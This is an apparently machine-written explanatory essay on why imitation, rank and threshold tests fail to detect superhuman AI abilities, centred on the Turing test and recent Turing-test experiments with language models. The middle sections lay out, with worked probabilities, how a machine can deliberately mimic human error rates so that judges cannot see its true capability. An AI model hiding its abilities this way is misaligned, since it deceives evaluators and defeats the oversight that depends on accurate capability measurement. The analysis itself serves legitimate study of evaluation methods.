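# Superhuman abilities that human-referenced intelligence tests do not detect

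## What human-referenced tests are and what counts as superhuman

Researchers have usually judged machine intelligence by comparing machines with people. Some tests require the machine to pass for a person in conversation. Others place it on a scale of human scores, or check whether it reaches a mark set by a sample of people. These comparisons are easy to understand, and for most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), machines fell so far below the human mark on most tasks that the top of the scale hardly mattered. It matters once a machine has an ability far outside the human range. For example, if the hardest problem on an arithmetic test involves five-digit numbers, a machine that can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers without error would get the same full marks as a careful schoolchild with a pencil, and nobody could tell them apart by their scores.

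That arithmetic paper is a human-referenced test, meaning a test whose pass mark, scale or answer key comes from human performance. Hernández-Orallo (2026) writes in *Artificiality's First Exam* that a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) whose difficulty is based on people or current AI systems either becomes circular or soon saturates. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them.

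### Imitation, rank and threshold

A machine passes an imitation test by being indistinguishable from a person. The best-known example is the Turing test, which Turing (1950) introduced in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He began with a party game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, and their replies are typewritten. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often as before. Later in the paper, he replaced the woman with a man, which led to the version people now know, in which an interrogator questions a machine and a human by text alone. The interrogator can raise any subject, from sonnets to chess problems, but cannot demand a practical demonstration.

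Turing forecast that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking correctly after five minutes of questions. He did not set this as a pass mark. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) argues that the average interrogator is a statistical figure, which only a jury of judges can supply, and that the machine has to resemble an ordinary person, not an exceptional one. On this reading, the test's target is average human performance, including mistakes.

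Rank tests, such as IQ tests, score test-takers by where they stand among people. IQ scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so each score corresponds to a degree of rarity. About 1 person in 6 scores above 115, 1 in 40 above 130 and 1 in 750 above 145. The forum post *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, which gives these figures, proposes rating machines the same way, by how rare a person would have to be to match them.

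*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) also defines its levels by rank. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine at least as capable as a person at most tasks. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. A "superhuman" system, the top level, must outperform 100% of humans, according to the summary in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

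A threshold test measures whether a machine reaches a human baseline, which is the score of a particular sample or type of person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the baseline. It divides cognition into ten parts, including general knowledge, mathematics and speed, each worth ten points out of a hundred, and adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people. A score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

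Other threshold tests measure their baseline directly. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out even what winning means. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the designers ranked the people who finished it by number of moves and took the upper-median performer (for example, the third of five) as the baseline. To score a machine on the level, they divide the baseline number of moves by the machine's number and square the result. If the baseline is 10 moves and the machine needs 100, it scores 1%.

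### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores

Rank tests give norm-referenced scores, which show where a test-taker stands in a human population. A criterion-referenced score shows what the test-taker can do, regardless of who else can do it.

A ten-kilometre road race produces both norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores. If a runner comes third in 41 minutes, the place is norm-referenced, because it depends entirely on who else entered, and the time is criterion-referenced. If a motorcycle entered one year and a jet aircraft the next, each would come first. The motorcycle would take about six minutes at 100 kilometres an hour and the jet about 40 seconds at 900, but their places would not show that difference.

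*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a criterion-referenced measure of a mental ability: the number of two-digit numbers a person can hold in short-term memory. A machine that held a million of them would score a million. But such scales cannot be compared with one another. Nobody can say how many remembered numbers equal one step up in reasoning, and that is a fair reason for wanting a human norm. Romero and his co-authors therefore want to combine the two approaches, using scales that describe what a task demands and tying each level to the share of the world's population that would succeed at it.

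Criterion-referenced scoring alone does not distinguish a machine that can multiply thousand-digit numbers from a schoolchild, because both can earn the result "can multiply five-digit numbers." The test must also extend to harder problems.

### Superhuman compared with whom?

An ability is superhuman (some writers say "over-human") when it exceeds that of a stated human comparison group under stated conditions of time and tools. The word means very little unless the group and conditions are specified. Many people cannot remember a new phone number, yet Yampolskiy (2020) notes in *Human ≠ AGI* that people have memorised 100,000 digits of pi with special techniques. A program that could recite 50,000 digits would be superhuman compared with nearly everyone but fall far short of the record holders.

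The same thing happened with video games. Researchers commonly score Atari-playing programs on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a fixed human baseline. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put human world records on that scale. Their median was about 4,400%, compared with 200% for Rainbow, a leading game-playing program of the time. Rainbow was superhuman compared with the baseline player, whom the paper describes as a beginner, but far below the best human players on record.

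Experts fall somewhere between typical people and record holders, and a machine's rating can depend on which experts it is compared with. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so they measure English writing against fluent, literate adults. Half of all skilled adults may already be well above the typical person. For multiplication, it is unclear whether the skilled adults are everyone who finished school or the few hundred people who compete at mental arithmetic, and the same machine would be rated differently against each group.

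Teams with tools set an even higher bar. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a competition on 23 problems from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics. About forty strong undergraduates and subject specialists worked in eight teams for four and a half hours, with the internet and their own code but no generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium solved 22% of the problems, more than the average team (19%) but less than the eight teams combined (35%, counting a problem as solved if any team solved it).

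Neither result deserves much weight, because the model's 22% is only five right answers and pooling gives the people eight attempts at each problem, while the model had one. The comparison dates from 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* has a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in the lead on mathematics benchmarks. But a newer model's result would still depend on which group of people it is compared with, and here that choice determines the headline result.

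Whether an ability counts as superhuman can also depend on how much time people are given. The model spent 5 to 20 minutes on a problem, while participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one. Epoch AI thinks it very possible that people would have done substantially better with more time. Thousand-digit multiplication is an extreme case. The school method requires a million single-digit multiplications, which would take about five weeks at one a second for eight hours a day, not counting the additions. A patient person could in principle do this, so the machine's advantage is speed and freedom from error. Yampolskiy suggests a lifetime as the outer limit, arguing that if an average person would need more than 120 years to learn something that a computer learns in seconds, people cannot learn it in any useful sense.

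For calculation, tools matter even more than time. If the person can use a laptop, the difference disappears, because they are then using the same kind of machine they were being compared with. "Superhuman" calculation therefore means calculation better than that of people without computers.

Published claims have often left these conditions vague. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found no real evidence for such claims in natural language understanding (NLU), because the benchmarks favoured the systems or made the comparison unfair in other ways. It added that nobody could claim the opposite either. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) concludes that human-level intelligence is "neither a neutral target nor a single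 threshold". These criticisms are right, but they matter most when machine and human scores are close. If the scores differ by a factor of a thousand, using a biased sample of graduate students will not change which is higher.

### How a test can miss an ability

A human-referenced test can miss a superhuman ability because no item measures it, because the score stops rising above a certain level of ability, or because showing the ability lowers the score.

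Any form of test can lack items for some abilities, and rank tests lack them almost by design. François Chollet, the creator of the ARC benchmarks, observes in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes that intelligence tests contain only tasks people can perform, since including others would be pointless. He is correct if the purpose is to rank people, because an item that everybody fails does not help rank them. His examples of tasks to which the human intellect is not adapted include multiplying ten-digit numbers. Yampolskiy lists programs with abilities that most examiners would not think to test, such as predicting a person's age and sex from an image of the retina or recovering passwords from the sound of typing. An interrogator in Turing's game can ask for anything, but has only a few minutes and a human idea of what is worth asking, so few would ask for a whole novel to be recited from memory.

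Rank and threshold tests are the ones with a ceiling, a point above which better performance no longer changes the score. The five-digit arithmetic paper tests calculation only up to a level that both the schoolchild and the machine can reach. A ranking reaches its ceiling when a system outperforms 100% of humans, because there is no higher percentile to award. The scale of Morris and colleagues therefore gives the same level to a system that narrowly beats the best person and to one that beats them a millionfold. (They class calculator software as "No AI", which raises the separate question of whether calculation belongs to intelligence at all.) Statistical refinements such as item response theory, which estimates ability from the difficulty of the items that a test-taker gets right, cannot determine from a perfect paper how much further the test-taker could have gone.

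Threshold tests often have a ceiling because their designers wanted one. GPT-5 already has all ten mathematics points in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, so a later model that solved open research problems would score no higher. The scheme is explicitly meant to measure the abilities of a well-educated individual, not a "superhuman aggregate" of everyone's knowledge and skill. *ARC-AGI-3* gives no further credit on a level once the machine is 1.15 times as efficient as the human baseline, and it caps the total score at 100%. Its designers give the example of a machine that finishes a level in 2 moves when the human baseline is 20. They treat this tenfold advantage as a likely exploit that would distort the average. The cap is sensible if the aim is to find out whether machines have caught up with people, but it also applies to a real tenfold advantage, which would appear in the raw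 move count but not in the published percentage.

Imitation tests are prone to the remaining failure, in which a superhuman ability lowers the machine's score. A machine gives itself away if it does anything a person could not, and Turing saw that arithmetic would be an example. A perfect score means the interrogator noticed nothing unusual, so a machine with a superhuman ability does best to hide it.

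Rank and threshold tests can likewise penalize an ability when people wrote the answer key. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) describes this problem for programs that sort images or texts into categories. A chess or Go program can show its superiority by beating the champion, without an examiner's judgment. But a classifier is usually marked against labels from human annotators, and treating those labels as the truth assumes that the annotators are better than any program trained on them. Annotators make mistakes, and when a label is wrong and the program is right, the program loses the mark, so a program that copied the annotators' errors would score higher.

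## Imitation tests, where doing too well counts against the machine

A machine can lose the imitation game by being too good at arithmetic. Turing discussed this problem at three points in his 1950 paper and gave a somewhat different answer each time.

Soon after setting out the rules of the imitation game, Turing wrote that a man who tried to pass for a machine would make a very poor showing, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Nobody would take that as proof that the man could not think. Turing asked whether a machine, likewise, might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a man does. He called this objection "a very strong one" but replied that it need not trouble us if someone does build a machine that plays the game well. His reply does not address machines that think but fail the game, which were the subject of the objection.

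Turing later considered the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. He was first inclined to ask whether they were any the worse for that. Read more sympathetically, he thought, the claim meant that an interrogator could set both players some arithmetic, and the machine "would be unmasked because of its deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine programmed for the game would not try to get the sums right, but would deliberately make mistakes "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". He added that a mechanical fault would probably show up as a bad choice of what sort of mistake to make, so the machine's errors must match people's in kind as well as in approximate frequency. Near the end of the paper, he suggested instead that a machine that learns would make mistakes without anyone arranging them.

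In 1950, a computer would already have had to hide its speed at arithmetic to pass as human. When Turing explained how digital computers work, he gave multiplying 3540675445 by 7076345687 as an example of a single operation. The answer has twenty digits, and a person using the school method would need several minutes of careful work to do the hundred single-digit multiplications and the additions.

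Turing tried to keep irrelevant differences out of the game. He did not want "to penalise a man for losing in a race against an aeroplane", so he let only typed words pass between the rooms. This hides differences in physical speed, looks and strength, but not in arithmetic, which typed answers can reveal.

### The wrong sum

In one of Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks the witness to add 34957 to 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721.

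The answer is exactly a hundred too low, which is what happens if someone forgets a carry. In the tens column, 5 and 6 and the 1 carried from the units make 12. If the 1 from that 12 isn't carried, the hundreds column comes to 16 instead of 17. Anyone who has added long numbers on paper has probably made this mistake.

This exchange may demonstrate the strategy that Turing describes later in the paper, though he does not say outright that the witness is the machine. He labels the replies "A", which could mean "answer" or player A, whose part the machine takes. IEEE Spectrum's *Turing's Error* treats the mistake as deliberate because so brilliant a mathematician is unlikely to have left it there by accident, and calls it "a type of Easter egg for the alert reader". The article offers no letter, draft or recollection in support. The best evidence for this reading is in the exchange itself.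 The 30-second pause must be deliberate, since no electronic computer would need it, and a dropped carry is the sort of mistake a good imitator would choose.

A duller possibility is that Turing added wrongly. He admitted elsewhere in the paper that when he works out what a machine will do, he calculates "in a hurried, slipshod fashion, taking risks", and his friend Robin Gandy remembered him writing the paper quickly. Another possibility is that the printer set a 6 for a 7. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited the 2004 reprint, had to work from the original printing in the journal *Mind* because the typescript has not survived. That printing has some wrong cross-references, a footnote with no marker in the text, and "infinitive" where Turing probably meant "infinite". Copeland adds notes on these errors but not on the sum.

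It is certain that the sum is wrong and that Turing recommended deliberate mistakes, but it is conjecture that he meant this digit as an example. Turing never points out the error in the paper, even in the passage on deliberate mistakes. Nobody is likely to settle the question without a draft in his hand, but it matters little because he states the strategy explicitly.

### Why a pass cannot reveal the ability

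Turing offered deliberate error as a way for the machine to win. It also affects what a win can prove:

1. To pass, a machine must give answers that the judge cannot tell from a person's.
2. An answer that displays a superhuman ability is one that a person could not have given under the same conditions, or could have given only by great luck.
3. A machine that passes has therefore given few such answers, or none that the judge noticed.
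4. That may be because it has no superhuman ability, or because it has one and did not use it.
5. The judge sees the same conversation in both cases, so a pass cannot tell them apart.

The first premise is a little too strict. Turing forecast that interrogators would pick correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time, so a machine could reveal that it is a machine in quite a few conversations, though not routinely, and still meet that figure.

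The judge must also ask the right question and be able to check the reply. A judge who has no calculator and has not worked out the product beforehand cannot tell whether a twenty-digit answer is correct, but speed is easier to notice. If the answer arrives within a second, the judge hardly needs to check it, which is presumably why Turing included the pause.

The second premise depends on who the human witness is, because some people calculate extraordinarily well. A correct answer to a hard sum is therefore evidence that the witness is a machine, but not proof. Suppose a judge sets multiplication problems that a person has a 0.1 chance of solving in the time allowed, while a machine answering as well as it can has a 0.999 chance. The judge initially thinks either witness is equally likely to be the machine. One witness then solves three problems. A person would do this with probability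 0.1³, or 0.001, and the machine with probability 0.999³, or about 0.997. The odds that this witness is the machine are now about 1,000 to 1.

A mistake counts almost as heavily the other way. A person gets one of these products wrong with probability 0.9 and the machine with probability 0.001, so a single wrong answer favours "person" by 900 to 1. If the witness misses the fourth product, the odds that it is a machine drop from about 1,000 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, almost back to where they started. A machine can therefore cancel three correct answers with one deliberate mistake, provided that the judge has not thought of the trick.

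A judge who has thought of this will notice that three out of four is still far too good, since a person would get exactly three right only about 1 time in 280. To be safe, the machine has to match the human rate and get only one such product in ten right. Each answer then has a 0.1 chance of being right and a 0.9 chance of being wrong, whether it comes from the person or the machine, so even a thousand more questions of the same kind would leave the odds unchanged. The judge would see the same replies whether the machine's real limit was ten digits or ten thousand.

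Besides matching the human error rate at one level of difficulty, the machine would have to get easy sums right about as often as people do, take longer over longer sums, and make mistakes like forgetting to carry instead of producing random digits. Turing described this sort of matching elsewhere in the paper, using the example of a digital computer imitating a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and gives slightly variable results. The digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print for pi. Turing suggested that it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, which would make it very difficult for an interrogator to tell the two machines apart. These answers would not show the interrogator that the digital computer could have printed pi to many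 more places.

### A test that looks for no difference

*Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) points out that graduate students in psychology learn early never to design an experiment to detect nothing, a mistake known as confirming the null hypothesis. The imitation test has this fault. If the judge finds no difference between the witnesses, perhaps there is none, or perhaps the judge failed to think of a question that would reveal one. No rule fixes how hard the judge should look. With arithmetic the problem is worse than Hayes and Ford suggest, because the questions that would reveal a difference are the ones the machine's programmers have prepared it to get wrong.

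Hayes and Ford also argued that such an experiment cannot measure anything, since it registers only complete success. Their example comes from the original party game: a man who failed to seem feminine in a tenth of what he said would almost always lose. This argument is overstated, because the share of judges who pick correctly measures partial success. A machine that judges identify 60% of the time has come closer to passing than one they identify 90% of the time. Turing used this measure in his forecast, which Hayes and Ford misreport as a 70% success rate in conversations of about ten minutes.

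But the score measures only how easily judges can tell the machine from a person, not whether the machine is better or worse than a person. One program might be unable to add 12 and 15, while another multiplies thousand-digit numbers instantly. If both always answer as well as they can and the judges ask for sums, the judges will identify both every time, and both will get the worst possible score. Even if programmers improved the second program a millionfold, its score would not change. Hayes and Ford's claim that the test measures nothing is therefore right about superhuman ability.

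Hayes and Ford wrote that the test has no room for "weaker, different, or even stronger forms of intelligence" than the human one. To win, a machine must hide any inhuman talents, and the people who build it end up with "an artificial con artist". Hayes and Ford were mostly worried about what AI researchers should spend their time on. Many programs are useful because they are unlike people, and they compared making one pretend to be bad at arithmetic to gluing a beak and feathers to an aeroplane. Someone who only wants to know whether a machine can think might reasonably accept the pretence, but an examiner who wants to know how far its abilities extend has more reason to object.

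Hayes and Ford point out that when Pascal described his mechanical calculator in the seventeenth century, few people could do arithmetic, and European academics were astonished that a machine could. As late as the Second World War, rapid mental calculation still counted as a sign of intellectual talent. By 1950, however, Turing could assume that flawless sums would give a machine away, because people had learned that machines could do arithmetic. Whether a superhuman ability exposes a machine therefore depends partly on what the judge has heard about machines. If nobody yet associates an ability with computers, the judge might simply think the witness unusually gifted.

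### Whether the fault matters if Turing claimed so little

Defenders of Turing reply that he never said a machine that fails is unintelligent. Copeland cites the passage about the man who is bad at sums as proof. If a machine can do something that ought to count as thinking and still stand out in conversation as very different from a man, then thinking cannot be defined as success in the game. Copeland concludes that success is not necessary for thinking, though it is arguably sufficient. He compares it to spontaneous breathing, which shows that a person is alive, although many patients who do not breathe spontaneously are alive too. Turing said in 1952 that he was not trying to define thinking.

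The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* makes the same defence in answer to the charge that the test is chauvinistic. According to the entry, Turing claims only that if a machine can hold a conversation with us, we have good grounds for thinking it has our kind of intelligence. The entry gives an example of an intelligent machine that would fail the test: it refuses on moral grounds to lie, so the interrogator could identify it by asking whether it was a machine. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) quotes a letter that supports this reading, which Turing wrote to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley in about June 1951. He told her that nobody would ever make a man by programming a computer, and that the result would "just be another species of the thinking genus."

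This is a convincing account of what Turing meant, and it answers the complaint that he wrongly denied intelligence to machines unlike us. However, it does not help an examiner find superhuman abilities. If passing the test is sufficient for thinking, a pass shows that a machine thinks but not how well it multiplies. On this account, failing the test proves nothing about a machine, and the machines that fail may well include the best calculators.

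An old objection to the Turing test also shows how the test can miss an extreme superhuman ability. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of artificial intelligence, imagined a machine with a table of suitable replies to everything an interrogator could say in the time available. It would pass by looking up its replies, presumably without thinking. Copeland answers that no real machine could store such a table or search it in a reasonable time, and that Turing needed his principle to hold only in the actual world. The imagined machine would have flawless recall of more text than all the people who ever lived could have memorised between them, but the judge would see only an ordinary conversation.

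### Mistakes that come from learning

Gonçalves has a different defence. He thinks that people who accuse Turing of encouraging tricks have misread him, and that the mistakes were supposed to be a by-product of learning. Towards the end of the 1950 paper, Turing proposed building a machine with a mind like a child's and then educating it. He wrote that if people prepare a machine for the game this way, "human fallibility" is "likely to be omitted in a rather natural way", without special "coaching".

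Gonçalves takes "omitted" to mean that fallibility is left out of the teaching, not out of the machine, because the machine picks up mistakes by itself. This reading fits Turing's next remark, that the processes a machine has learnt do not give a hundred per cent certainty of result, since otherwise it could not unlearn them. In a lecture of about 1951, Turing also condemned arranging a machine's experiences so that it builds itself into a form somebody intended beforehand, calling this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as putting a man inside. Gonçalves concludes that a machine specially prepared for the test is not a valid player, and that nobody has yet seen a practical Turing test.

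This reading fits the later passage well but fits the earlier one poorly, since Turing states there that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately introduce mistakes. He evidently noticed the tension, because he added a parenthesis telling the reader to reconcile the two passages, though he didn't reconcile them himself.

Suppose that Gonçalves is right all the same, and only machines with honest mistakes may play. Nothing about learning guarantees that a machine will make as many mistakes as a person. Children who have the same lessons end up with very different error rates, and a machine might learn to multiply much better than any of them. The judge would then catch it by its accuracy, as before. If it happens to learn arithmetic about as well as people do, it can pass, and in that case the pass would not be hiding anything. (It would still run on hardware that does exact arithmetic,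 so it would lack the ability only if the program had no way of using that hardware for sums.)

The judge cannot tell this machine from one that works out every product exactly and then spoils nine answers in ten, because both get the invented products right with probability 0.1. To tell them apart, somebody has to inspect the program, find out how its makers trained it, or test it outside the game. A rule against coaching restricts how people prepare the machine, and the judge cannot enforce it through the conversation.

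### The intelligence of one species

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agrees that anything that passes the imitation game must be intelligent. But he argues that the game tests for human intelligence in particular, which is narrower than what Turing hoped it would test.

French illustrates this with a parable about a northern island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there fail to define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they cannot tell it from a gull on a radar screen. Bullets and soap bubbles correctly fail, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. The philosophers say that failing the test proves nothing, as Turing's defenders say of his. French replies that such a test is nearly useless, because perhaps nothing except a gull from that island would ever pass it. The jet is the most relevant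 example for superhuman abilities, because it flies faster than any gull and its speed is one of the features that would distinguish it from a gull on the screen.

French's argument about people relies on what he calls subcognitive questions, which bring out associations we are not aware of having. For instance, people recognise "butter" as a word sooner if they have just seen "bread". They also have opinions about names they have never seen before, and most would think "Flugblogs" a dreadful name for a breakfast cereal. The interrogator can collect reaction times and ratings from a sample of people the day before, put the same questions to the two witnesses, and judge the one closer to the average to be the human. French thought only something that had experienced the world as we do could match those averages. He says a being just like us but with eyes on its knees would have different enough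 associations for the test to detect it.

Scoring by closeness to the human average explicitly penalises a machine for doing too well. The interrogator would reject both a machine that recognised every word in a millisecond and one that took a minute, because neither would match the human times. Questions like these are also hard to ban. French argues that any reasonable set of questions will draw on unconscious associations somewhere, including Turing's own question about whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet.

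French made his prediction in 1990, long before language models learned from enormous quantities of human writing. Whether a machine needs a human life to pass is a question for the later experiments. His point about what a pass shows holds either way, since a model that reproduces human associations from text has shown only that it can reproduce them. French also complained that the test gives no degrees of intelligence, although we readily rank spiders, sparrows, dogs, monkeys, eight-year-olds and adults. His list ends with adults, but a measure that gave degrees could extend beyond them.

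### What the judge learns from a failure

A judge can learn more about a machine's abilities when it fails an imitation test than when it passes. Suppose the judge asks for Turing's product of two ten-digit numbers, and the witness gives the correct twenty digits within a second. That reply is very good evidence that the witness is a machine and that it calculates better than any person without tools. If the judge can paste in numbers from a file, they can double the length of the numbers with each new question, reaching 10,240 digits after ten doublings. As long as the machine answers as well as it can, a dozen questions would give the judge a fair idea of the length at which it starts to make mistakes.

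If a machine answers hard sums too well, the judge identifies it as a machine and it fails, just as a program that replied "seven" to every question would. The judge and anyone who reads the transcript can see the difference, but the score does not record it. The organisers could mark the sums separately for correctness, but that would add an arithmetic test to the conversation, and a machine built to pass as human would still get most of the hard sums wrong.

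## What exposed and what disguised language models in Turing tests

Turing expected flawless arithmetic to give a machine away. Early contests could hardly test this, because the programs were so weak at conversation. The Loebner Prize, founded in 1990, rewarded the program that behaved most like a person in a five-minute Turing test. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) describes how programmers made chatbots commit typing errors to seem more human. A.L.I.C.E., which won the prize in 2000, 2001 and 2004, picked its replies from a very long list of canned answers. In another contest, the program Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges while posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English. This persona made the judges more willing to forgive its bad grammar and ignorance.

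Turing had recommended that machines make mistakes to hide their strengths, but these programs used mistakes to cover for what they could not do. The judges who thought Goostman was human had not missed any extensive knowledge, because it had none.

Hayes and Ford mention the opposite mistake, in which a human participant in the Loebner contest was judged to be a machine because they wrote long, well-informed paragraphs. The paragraphs were not superhuman, since a person wrote them. A witness who seems too good to be human has exceeded what the judge expects of people, which may be much less than people can do.

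### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used Turing's arrangement of one judge and two witnesses, a human and a machine. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. The judge typed to both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human and gave a reason. After exclusions, they analysed 1,023 games.

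The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the interrogators could recognise a weak program. They gave the language models one of two prompts (written instructions that a model receives before the conversation). In the basic prompt, they explained that this was a Turing test and that the goal was to convince the interrogator that the model was human, and they included the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character for the model to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

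A machine's win rate is the share of its games in which the judge picked it as the human. If judges cannot tell the machine from the human, the win rate should be about 50%.

| Machine and prompt | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, basic | 26% | 47% | – |
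| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | – |

Across both groups in the five-minute games, GPT-4.5 won 73% with the persona and 36% without it, while LLaMa won 56% with the persona and 38% without it. These results partly answer Hayes and Ford's complaint that the test is designed to detect nothing. The judges usually recognised ELIZA, so they were not simply guessing, and GPT-4.5's 73% with the persona is well above chance, which makes it a measured difference rather than a failure to find one.

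Turing forecast that judges would be right at most 70% of the time, which is an easier standard for a machine to meet than a 50% win rate. With the basic prompt, which included no persona, judges were right 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 and 62% against LLaMa. Both models therefore met Turing's standard, although the undergraduate judges alone were right slightly more than 70% of the time against each.

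Jones and Bergen added the fifteen-minute games to find out whether judges had run out of time. This study had 205 new participants and 396 games, with nearly three times as many messages in each conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 took its place, and its lower rate may come from the change of model, the extra time or both. LLaMa played in both studies, and its win rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%, a drop small enough to be chance. Even with ten more minutes, judges evidently could not catch either model reliably. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests of an hour or more might be more demanding.

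The format also left little room for some superhuman abilities to show. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the typical five-minute conversation had eight messages, so a witness sent about four replies, or 1,200 characters at most. A machine that had memorized whole novels could have recited only a paragraph or two. The researchers also delayed the machines' replies according to message length, which hid how fast the machines could write, much as the 30-second pause does in Turing's sample dialogue.

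### What the judges asked and noticed

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, such as asking what the witness had done that day or did for a living. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, and checked its awareness of its situation in 13%, for example by asking about the weather. They tested knowledge or reasoning, including knowledge of current events, in only 12%. These categories overlap because a judge could do several of these things in one game. So in about seven games out of eight, the judge asked nothing that could have revealed exceptional knowledge or calculation.

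The judges who did best tended to type something strange, such as random letters, or to try a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. These tactics were fairly rare, and Jones and Bergen note that the judges who used them may have been more skilful to begin with. Questions about the weather and about human experiences worked worst. Models can answer questions about experience because they have learned from a great deal of writing about what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on one's face.

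The judges' reasons also mostly concerned how witnesses communicated. Linguistic style, such as typos, accounted for 27% of the reasons, and conversational flow, such as repeatedly avoiding questions, accounted for 23%. Knowledge and reasoning came up much less often than either. Many judges reported only a gut feeling.

Some judges who mentioned knowledge based their verdicts on a lack of it. One chose a witness as human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Another chose a witness who had made an error. This is close to saying that the other witness knew too much, but it is weaker, because the other witness may not have known the answer either. Few judges looked for a lack of knowledge, but verdicts based on it were among the most accurate, so it seems to have helped those who noticed it. This is only a correlation, though, and something that "any AI should know"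 might be a fact that many people know too.

In these experiments, neither self-reported knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted judges' accuracy. Several judges picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of a modern AI system. Overall, judges picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o (21%), although GPT-4o can do vastly more.

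In an earlier experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), each judge talked for five minutes to a single witness, either a person or a machine. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22%, and they called real people human more often than GPT-4. Style and social or emotional cues again mattered more than intelligence in the traditional sense.

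### Judges who thought the machine too intelligent

In a smaller experiment, the model's ability played a much larger part in exposing it. Restrepo Echavarría reported in 2025 that interrogators correctly identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten Turing tests, which he ran with different interrogators and participants. When he asked what had given the machine away, they said, in effect, that it had answered more intelligently than the human. He concluded that the model fails the test precisely because its intellectual abilities surpass those of individual people. He also noted that ChatGPT had reportedly outscored 99.9% of people on a verbal IQ test.

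Interrogators who were guessing would be very unlikely to get nine out of ten verdicts right. The probability of at least nine is 11 in 1,024, or just over 1%; Restrepo Echavarría's figure of less than 1% is correct for exactly nine. But ten games are too few to establish that the model falls short of Turing's forecast. Interrogators who were right 70% of the time in the long run would still get nine or ten verdicts right in about 15% of such experiments. Giunti's reply, *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (2025), argues that the criteria are too rigid and rejects the conclusion that the model fails.

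The interrogators' explanation is also hard to interpret. A witness who spells correctly, writes full sentences and answers every part of a question may well seem more intelligent, and Jones and Bergen would probably have classed some of the interrogators' remarks as comments on style. "More intelligent than the human" compares the machine only with the one person in the other conversation, and the Loebner participant shows how easily a judge can find a person too articulate. Even the IQ result is within the human range, since about eight million people would equal or outscore a machine that beats 99.9% of people. Any argument that ChatGPT-4 is too able to be one person has to rely on the breadth of its knowledge, which a verbal IQ score does not measure.

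The persona results limit the claim further, because GPT-4.5 should not have won 73% of its games if great ability were enough to prevent a pass. Restrepo Echavarría may still be right about models that answer in their usual manner. Judges caught GPT-4o with the basic prompt in 79% of games. At that rate, they would have about a one-in-three chance of catching it in at least nine of ten games. The two experiments are therefore compatible, although their explanations of what gave the machines away differ.

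### The normal person as a character

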